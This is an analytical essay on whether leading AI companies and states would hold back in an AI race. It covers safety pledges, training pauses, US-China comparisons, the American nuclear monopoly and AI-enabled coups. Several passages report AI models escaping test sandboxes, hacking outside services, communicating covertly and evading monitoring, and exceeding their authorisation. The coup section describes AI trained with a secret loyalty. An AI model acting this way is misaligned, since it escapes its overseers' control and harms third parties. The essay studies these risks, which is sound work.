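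The competition can continue indefinitely only as long as no one is both able and willing to end it. A state that could stop every rival from building advanced AI, even for a few years, might use that time to make its position permanent.

### Acting on a false belief

Governments may have to decide without good evidence whether a lead is decisive. In 1949, filters on American aircraft picked up traces of the first Soviet nuclear test, but some officials needed more evidence before they believed it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* doubts that anything like those filters will reveal the first superintelligence. Even its makers might take time to recognise it.

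In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more for peace than what AGI can do. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, worries about what would happen if the United States or China thought the other was on the verge of superintelligence. The worry predates the present race. Government Executive (2018) reported that participants in RAND workshops considered how AI might help one country find another's nuclear weapons, and thought the threatened country might build more weapons or even consider striking first.

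The United States acted on a false belief of this kind around 1960, when many Americans thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his election campaign, and early in 1961 his administration sped up missile production. Later that year, satellite photographs showed that the United States was ahead. It kept building, and by 1967 it had 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

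A false belief about what losing the race would mean could also make AI less safe. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a follower that wrongly believes coming second would be as bad as a disaster will take greater risks to win. The leader then has to cut its precautions to stay ahead, even if it knows the follower is mistaken.

In the same collection, Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how speed affects safety. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed itself leads to accidents because competitors cut corners. Kreps's proposal would also require competitors to reveal capabilities they have strong reasons to hide.

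*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests preparing for a rival's progress instead of relying entirely on being first. It recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons. These measures would help against a rival with a large but temporary lead, which the evidence suggests is the most likely kind. They might not help against a rival with a decisive lead, so a government that thinks such a lead is close will probably keep racing.

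## Whether leading companies have held back

No company has had a decisive lead, so nobody has seen how a company would use one. But several companies have been ahead by weeks or months while their own staff worried about what their models could do. Their promises and actions during those periods are the best evidence available, though this evidence is mostly about delaying dangerous systems, and little of it concerns refusing to dominate other people.

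### Three kinds of responsible use

A leader shows safety restraint when it delays or limits a system because it may be unsafe, and power restraint when it declines to use its lead to dominate rivals or its own citizens. Many people would also expect a responsible leader to share the benefits of its systems, for instance through low prices, taxes or gifts.

Suppose a company tests a new model for six months, fixes every fault it finds, and then sells the model only to one government, which uses it to spy on its opponents. The company has shown restraint about safety but not about power. If it had instead published the weights as soon as training ended, anyone could have used the model for free, but the company would have skipped the tests.

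In February 2026 Anthropic came close to being a real example of a leading company holding back. On 24 February it dropped its pledge to stop developing models that it could not make safe enough. The same week, however, it limited how its models could be used to exercise power, refusing to let the Pentagon use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. That refusal lost it government business when Trump told federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its models.

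OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon. Two months later, in *Our principles* (2026), Altman promised to resist AI's potential to "consolidate power in the hands of the few". The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* describes the principles as partly a reply to critics of the deal. Altman did not say what OpenAI would refuse to do for a customer or a government.

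OpenAI used to limit how much its investors could earn. According to its *Planning for AGI and beyond*, the cap shared the gains with society and removed the temptation to deploy something catastrophic for the sake of unlimited profit. OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. Its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the company, so the public may still gain a great deal if OpenAI does well, but the temptation that the cap was meant to remove has returned.

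OpenAI also shortened its mission statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) found no mention of safety in the 2024 version, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) connects the change with the move to a for-profit structure. A mission statement binds a company to very little, but OpenAI has made more specific promises.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

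In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A cautious leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues needs this promise from its follower. But OpenAI could avoid acting on it, because OpenAI decides whether the other project is safety-conscious, the details depend on case-by-case agreements, and a better-than-even chance of success within two years is only a "typical" trigger.

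The condition for OpenAI to stop competing has arguably been met. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without human help, and Anthropic presents itself as safety-conscious. OpenAI still competes with Anthropic, but it could reply that the clause applies only if another project gets close to AGI "before we do". On that reading, neither company has to stop when the two are level, which is when the race is most dangerous.

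Altman's principles of April 2026 don't include the Charter's clause about stepping aside. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so the company has not formally withdrawn the promise. Altman also said OpenAI would be open about when and why its principles changed, but he didn't mention the clause or explain why he had left it out.

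### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Under the 2025 version, the company does not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a "Critical" capability, it must sufficiently reduce the risks during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

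If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

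Whether OpenAI could reasonably relax its safeguards because a rival has released a model without them depends on the type of danger. Suppose the rival's model gives terrorists a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A second model that gives them the same help adds very little risk, so holding back would do little to protect the public. But if each model has an independent 10 per cent chance of escaping control and causing a disaster, the rival's recklessness does not excuse OpenAI, because two such models bring the total risk to 19 per cent and five bring it to 41 per cent.

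OpenAI would make all of these judgements itself. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it sets few requirements for the level of assurance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, whose thresholds mostly date from 2023.

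Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic introduced it in September 2023, it pledged to pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety measures. The pledge had an exception for emergencies, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, though people often call it unconditional. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards.

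Version 3.0, of February 2026, went much further. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new promise therefore requires restraint when pausing would put the company at the least disadvantage. It also will not often apply, because leads are short. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

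There is a decent argument for such conditions. If one company stops and three equally capable ones continue, the world is only slightly safer, and the company that cared most about safety has less influence. But if the rivals reason the same way, nobody stops.

Both companies have also made promises that do not mention rivals. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out. Anthropic also has a financial reason to reach that conclusion late, because its value depends on continuing to build AI.

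### GPT-2, Google's chatbots and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had said that they reproduced the model with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

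OpenAI gave up little by delaying GPT-2, since it had no product to sell. In *Our principles*, Altman calls the fear of releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but says it led OpenAI to its practice of releasing models step by step. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless, but that does not make the nine-month delay a mistake, because nobody knew it beforehand.

Google held back for longer. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena, and two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted the public to try it. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives refused because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI. Google kept its chatbots from the general public until March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared. Google also had a commercial reason to wait, because a chatbot that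 answers questions directly might reduce clicks on search advertisements.

Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but didn't release it, partly because it did not want to start a race. The release of ChatGPT that November started one anyway, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. By holding Claude back, Anthropic may have let OpenAI take the position it has held with consumers ever since. Amodei is presumably referring to such decisions when he says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission.

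### OpenAI's two training pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI immediately stopped its strongest models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. On 7 August it decided that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyber attacks.

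In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had slowed down. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) on the latest models it meant to release, and it was also holding back its largest planned run of this kind. Smaller training runs continued, and customers could still use OpenAI's products. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

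OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Before the summer, it monitored only the runs it considered riskiest. It now monitors every run in which its strongest models use tools during reinforcement learning or testing, and it estimates that the monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it covers. If the staff on call can't rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the run.

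In early September, Altman told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, points out that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had closed its $200-a-month plan to new subscribers. A pause would have cost OpenAI less than usual because it could have used the chips freed from training to serve paying customers.

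OpenAI's next pause followed a security incident and had nothing to do with rivals. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained it and stopped training and running its most capable models internally. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents broke out of their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the internet and found channels for communicating with each other.

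OpenAI fixed the faults and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of this only on 23 October. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker claim than having found no route at all.

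OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to continue. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had reviewed its systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had since fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

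In OpenAI's 30 November essay *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often had to make such decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. OpenAI wants shared standards so that careful companies do not fall behind.

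### A cancelled release and Anthropic's delays

During the September pause, OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release it, because Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 a few days earlier and taken first place on Artificial Analysis's index. But businesses also do not want an agent that exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra.

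Anthropic's first pause of the year resembled OpenAI's. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic looked for similar incidents and found that its own models had broken into three outside organisations during tests since April. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted cyber tests run by outside companies and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

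In November, without an incident to prompt it, Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems, and it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models.

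Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic was ahead when it announced this, at least on Artificial Analysis's index, where Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first. Its rivals did not wait, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November.

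Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" for such a close race. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which wants a much longer pause, and he thinks the model behind this estimate understates the delay slightly. He is more hopeful about waiting periods:

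| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that the waiting period applies to every new model from now on. The effect on office work is larger because the delays add up, since each delayed model is also late to start helping develop the next one.

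Some evidence suggests that the November delay did Anthropic little harm. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors. The company then released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, listed its shares on 19 November and presented the delay as a safety measure 11 days later. The shares rose by about 8 per cent that morning, although some funds had to buy them that day for technical reasons. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus is a serious legal risk.

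### Selling later and building later

Leading companies may hold back when a danger becomes clear to them, or they may do so only briefly, after something has gone wrong and when no rival is close enough to take advantage. Each explanation fits parts of this record.

| What the company held back | For how long | After an incident? | Closest rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of the full GPT-2 | almost 9 months | No | No commercial rival |
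| Release of Google's chatbots | about 3 years | No | None with a popular chatbot before ChatGPT |
| Release of the first Claude | more than half a year | No | OpenAI, level or ahead |
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | 3.5 months | No | Several months behind, in Amodei's view |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | indefinitely | No, after failed tests | Anthropic, level or ahead |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | 2 weeks | Yes | Anthropic, about level |
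| Anthropic's riskier training, summer 2026 | several weeks | Yes | OpenAI, about level |
| OpenAI's frontier training, September 2026 | 11 days | Yes | Anthropic, level or ahead |
| Anthropic's pretraining, from November 2026 | at least 6 weeks | No | OpenAI and Google, a few months behind at most |

The table shows that companies sometimes hold back even when rivals are close. In 2026, both companies paused while a rival was level or nearly level with them. Companies also sometimes hold back before any harm has occurred, as they did with the November delay and most of the withheld releases.

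Leading companies have put off selling a model for months or even years, but none is known to have put off building one for more than a few weeks. A company that withholds a model from customers loses revenue but can still use the model to develop the next one. Anthropic even gained good publicity when it held back Mythos Preview and gave it to selected organisations to repair their software. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that holding the model back had probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. That is a real sacrifice, but Anthropic kept working while it held the model back.

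The explanation that companies respond to plain danger fits their behavior better, but in training, a danger seems to become plain to a company only after it has happened to that company. Both OpenAI pauses and Anthropic's summer pause began only after models had broken into other people's systems or escaped onto the internet. Amodei and Altman had warned of dangers from advanced AI for years, yet OpenAI still wasn't monitoring all its tool-using training runs in July 2026. Responding after an accident helps if accidents start small, but it doesn't protect against a first accident too severe to recover from.

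The sample is small and includes only public cases. It would omit a company that quietly dropped a dangerous project, or one that found a danger and carried on without disclosing it. Anthropic's November delay is the only known case of a company in the lead postponing training when a rival was close and no incident had forced it to. If Anthropic extends the delay in January while Google and OpenAI continue, that would be much stronger evidence of restraint than the first six weeks.

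### Whether restraint would protect the companies already ahead

Critics say the leading AI companies call for restraint out of self-interest, because strict rules are expensive to follow and these companies can afford them more easily than their competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says that regulation suited to companies with large legal teams would let today's leaders write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also asks who would supervise the officials with the power to stop an AI project.

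A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that testing and resident inspectors cost every frontier developer $100 million a year. That is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year, but 20 per cent for a challenger that takes in $500 million. Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most start-ups, including Argil if it stays in video, but not the few that try to catch up with Anthropic.

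The waiting period, by contrast, would burden the leader more than its followers. It covers new models with significantly greater capabilities than existing ones, so on a natural reading a follower whose model only matched the frontier would not have to wait. Each time the leader moved ahead, it would have to do without its new model's help with research for two or three months. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so Anthropic would have a lot to lose. A proposal meant only to protect Anthropic from challengers would require expensive tests but no waiting period.

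The companies' other requests are mixed evidence. Amodei acknowledged in September that people accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, or using regulation for its own benefit. In November he opposed any weakening of developers' liability and said that states should mostly be free to go further than federal law. He also wanted a defined procedure for blocking a model, to prevent arbitrary decisions. This partly answers Le Pogam's question about officials. But a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress, which leaked in October, would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic said after the leak that it would change that part.

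A self-interested company can still be right about a danger, and one that holds back voluntarily has an ordinary motive for wanting a law. Anthropic loses ground to Google every week that it waits alone. If a law made both wait, Anthropic could be just as careful without falling behind. Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and the companies' record in 2026 gives him little reason to exempt Anthropic.

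## Whether a leading state would hold back

A company can delay a model, but its government can order the model offline, as the US government did with Fable 5. The government also decides how soldiers, spies and police use AI. Whether a large lead turns into domination therefore depends more on the leading state than on the leading company.

The usual American argument is that somebody will have such a lead, and that a democracy would do less harm with it than a dictatorship. Few people argue that every state could be trusted with it.

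### The case for a democratic lead

Anthropic makes this argument at length in its paper *2028*, which describes two scenarios for that year. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, China won't have comparable models until 2029 or 2030, and the United States has enough leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance and trade. In the bad one, Chinese models are only a few months behind, but China has adopted them faster, sells them cheaply abroad and uses them to break into other countries' infrastructure. The argument depends on four claims: that somebody will lead, that the leader's political system shapes how it uses AI, that democracies are better at checking power, and that a large lead gives the leader time to work on safety.

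It is unclear what a leading country would be leading in. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that different countries may be ahead in different capabilities, and only briefly. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its paper that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. But it argues that some capabilities matter on their own. If a Chinese company had built Mythos Preview first, the Chinese government would have had first access to a system that finds and combines software flaws on its own. This is a good answer for cyber attacks. It shows that somebody will be first with each dangerous capability, but it doesn't show that the same country will be first with all of them.

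Much evidence supports the claim that political systems shape how AI is used. Chinese police in Xinjiang, for example, have used facial recognition and biometric records to control the Uyghur minority on a scale that officers alone could not manage. Bauschard objects that Amodei warns of AI escaping human control, yet assumes when discussing China that existing governments will control the same AI. If nobody can control a system, it matters little which country built it. Anthropic's claim still holds for systems that people can control, which include most of those in use today. But even with these systems, the leading country's politics can change. A lead gained by the United States would pass to later presidents, who might not use it well.

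Elections, courts and a free press give people ways to stop a government that abuses AI, and the next government can undo some of the damage. But these checks mostly protect a country's own citizens. A Pakistani can't vote in American elections, and the American constitution's limits on searches generally don't protect foreigners abroad. Defenders of a democratic lead can rightly reply that imperfect checks on repression at home are better than none, but democracies have a less reassuring record in how they treat other countries.

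A lead can help with safety, because the leader can slow down by roughly the length of its lead without falling behind, while a close race gives everyone reasons to cut corners. But the follower may try to stop the leader before the gap widens. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or sabotage the American effort before the advantage became durable. The Cairo Review adds that uncertainty about who was ahead could lead either country to consider attacking the other's data centres. It also notes that Amodei himself said in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

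Anthropic expects the opposite, that China would be more willing to discuss safety if the United States were far ahead. This might be right if Beijing saw no hope of catching up and trusted the American terms. But Beijing would have more reason to speed up if it thought the terms would keep it permanently behind.

Even if all four claims are true, they don't justify racing whatever the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China would have a 20 per cent chance of abusing a decisive lead and the United States a 5 per cent chance. Suppose also that a crash programme would raise the chance that the United States leads instead of China from 80 to 95 per cent. The programme would then lower the overall chance of abuse by 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percentage points. If the haste raised the chance of an equally bad accident by more than that, the programme would do more harm than good. The smaller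 the difference between the two governments, the less extra accident risk the programme could justify. If the American figure were 15 per cent instead of 5, the limit would be only 0.75 points.

### The United States and China, by the same questions

Private companies own the strongest American models. The president can restrict their exports and cancel their government contracts, but he doesn't appoint their managers. Private companies also build many of the leading Chinese models, and the Cairo Review says these companies have little or no connection with the army. Anthropic says the army is buying DeepSeek models. Both can be true, because anyone can run a model with open weights without its developer's help. Chinese companies, unlike American ones, have almost no means of refusing their government. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the work of the intelligence services, and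 no independent court would hear an appeal.

If a US president misused AI, judges, Congress, state governments, journalists or voters might stop him. All of them can fail, and Congress has often left national security to the president. In China, Xi leads the party, the state and the armed forces, and the legislature abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018. By early 2026, purges had hit five of the six officers who had joined him on the Central Military Commission in 2022. People who object to Xi's use of AI can't vote him out, but public anger still has some influence. The government abandoned its zero-Covid policy within weeks of the street protests of November 2022, though the spread of the virus and the cost of the policy were also pushing it to change course.

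Both states have spied on their own people on a huge scale. China also detained perhaps a million or more people in Xinjiang, and in 2022 the UN human rights office said that the treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims there might amount to crimes against humanity. In the United States, the National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls for more than a decade. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, an appeals court found it unlawful in 2015 and Congress ended it the same year. The American abuse was much less severe, and the country had institutions that could end it. However, it took a leak to prompt them to act, and Snowden had to go into exile.

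The American and Chinese records are closer in cyberspace, where both governments treat foreign computer networks as legitimate targets. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside American energy, water and transport networks, in some cases for at least five years, apparently so that they could disrupt them in a conflict. The United States and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, which actually destroyed equipment in another country.

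The United States has used military force abroad far more often than China. It invaded Iraq in 2003 on the basis of false claims about weapons, captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, and fought Iran later that year. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, citing Al Jazeera, says American forces reportedly used Claude in the Maduro operation. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, although it threatens Taiwan and harasses its neighbours' ships in the South China Sea. That record is little evidence of restraint, because for most of that time China was too weak to dominate anyone the United States protected.

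China says it will never seek hegemony, and it has promised since 1964 never to be the first to use nuclear weapons. The United States has made no such promise about nuclear weapons, and its officials speak openly of dominance in AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is one of the few specific limits both governments have endorsed.

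Amodei considers mass surveillance and mass propaganda by a democracy against its own people entirely illegitimate, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. But he considers the same tools legitimate against autocracies, and wants intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who expects an American leader to follow this advice could reasonably fear an American lead.

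### How much worse a Chinese lead would be

In the worst case, a ruling party that could replace its informers, police and soldiers with AI might never have to give up power. People who wanted a different government, or had a better idea of how to live, would have no way to bring it about. Taiwan, which shares much of China's culture, became a democracy in the 1980s and 1990s after decades of one-party rule. A regime with total surveillance could have prevented that. A secure regime might let people say what they like, since speech could no longer threaten it, but few dictatorships have done so, and the freedom would last only as long as the rulers wished.

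A Chinese lead would probably also be narrow, because China has far fewer chips. An authoritarian state would then be leading a close race, with the United States desperate to catch up.

China's ruling party puts staying in power first, so it has a strong reason to fear an AI it can't control. Chinese officials have told companies to hold off on buying American chips that would speed up their work, which suggests that they have priorities other than winning. If the main danger is that AI escapes control, this caution may matter more than whether a state holds elections. Local officials and companies have hidden dangers from the party's leaders before, under pressure to report good news, and we don't know how well the caution would hold up if they did so again.

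A president who had AI that could replace soldiers and officials might also become impossible to remove. People outside the United States and China can't vote in either country. A Uyghur and an American would be much safer under an American lead, but it's less clear that an Iranian would be. I think American democracy is a strong reason to expect less repression at home, but a weak reason to expect less domination abroad. I also think the difference in repression at home would shrink quickly if AI weakened the checks on the American government.

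### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States, a democracy, was once the only country with a weapon that could have helped it dominate its rivals. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, dropped two more on Japanese cities within a month, and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949.

For much of that time it had very few bombs. Its stockpile was 2 at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In early 1947, David Lilienthal, who had just become head of the civilian agency in charge of the bombs, found that none was assembled and ready for use. The air force had only about 30 bombers able to carry them. In May 1949 a military committee studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities and concluded that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender.

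Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote in 1946 that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviets left Berlin and eastern Germany. The philosopher Bertrand Russell also favoured threatening war to make Moscow accept international control of the bomb.

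President Harry Truman never adopted a policy of preventive war against the Soviet Union. The practical objections were strong, since the Soviet army could have overrun Western Europe and the United States had demobilised most of its own forces. Officials also thought they had more time. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviets had tested a bomb, an American intelligence estimate gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for their first one. Truman also had moral objections. In September 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs, he said publicly that preventive war was "the weapon of dictators". That month the air force suspended the head of its war college for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

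The United States also made a conditional offer to give up its nuclear monopoly. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines onwards, and would inspect every country. No state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

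The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which all states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would negotiate controls separately. Moscow also wanted to keep its veto. It had reason to dislike Baruch's terms, because the Americans would keep their bombs during the transition and their knowledge permanently, while a body in which American allies had a majority would inspect Soviet territory. Truman could also object to the Soviet terms, which would have required him to disarm before anyone could check whether Stalin was building a bomb, as Stalin was in fact doing as fast as he could. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

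This case counts against Anthropic's expectation that a large lead brings cooperation. The American lead could hardly have been larger, and the Soviet Union negotiated while racing to catch up. But Stalin might have refused any terms, so we can't conclude from this case that a smaller lead would have worked better.

When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, Truman sent about 60 B-29s, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to bases in Britain. The public assumed that they carried atomic bombs, but they had none and were not equipped to carry them. Truman refused that July to hand the bombs over to the military, saying they were for wiping out "women and children and unarmed people". The Western powers supplied the city by air for almost a year, until Stalin lifted the blockade. Truman used his nuclear monopoly as a vague threat and chose a slow, expensive airlift that avoided war.

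Truman was less restrained about building weapons. After the Soviet atomic test, the scientists who advised the government on atomic energy, led by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as an atomic bomb. Most of them thought that the United States should set an example by never building one, and that its atomic bombs would be enough to deter the Soviets. At a meeting on 31 January 1950 that lasted about seven minutes, Truman asked whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb. His advisers said yes, and he ordered the work to continue. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one in 1955. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of stupidity.

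### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Truman showed some restraint in using his power, but he could have done little with 13 unassembled bombs. His refusal to start a war in 1950 is better evidence of restraint because he had far more bombs, but by then the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons. He didn't restrain the weapons programme at all once he believed a rival could match it. If a state leading in AI behaved the same way, it would refrain from open attack but keep building more advanced AI.

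An atomic bomb is useful for almost nothing except destruction or the threat of it, so a president has to make one terrible decision to use it. A government can use AI to win a little more from each trade negotiation, break into one more network or watch one more group of people, without ever deciding to dominate anyone. It can also use AI to watch journalists or win an election, which Truman could not have done with atomic bombs. Moral horror at mass killing influenced Truman, but it would not necessarily stop a government from using AI in these ways.

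Other differences should make an AI leader more cautious. Its main rivals already have nuclear weapons that would probably survive an attack, which the Soviet Union did not have in 1946. AI also spreads through commerce, stolen weights and copied methods, so a monopoly might be harder to keep for four years, as the United States did with nuclear weapons. But if AI sped up its own development, as nuclear weapons could not, the leader's advantage could grow while it waited.

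### How AI could make a coup easier

A government that held back abroad might still use AI against its own citizens. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. So far, people trying to seize power have needed soldiers and officials to obey them. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers were slow to act, and legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law within hours. Yoon later lost his office. If he had sent AI-controlled machines that followed his orders exactly, they might have kept the legislators out.

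The fewer people an illegal order needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse and raise the alarm. If an order needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent. If AI lets 20 people do the same job, the chance is about 82 per cent. Real people influence each other, so the odds would differ, but a smaller group is also easier to choose for its loyalty.

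Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help such a group:

- AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be openly loyal to the head of state, or to a company's chief executive, instead of to the law.
- Someone who helps train a system could give it a secret loyalty, which it would keep when a government or army later adopted it.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

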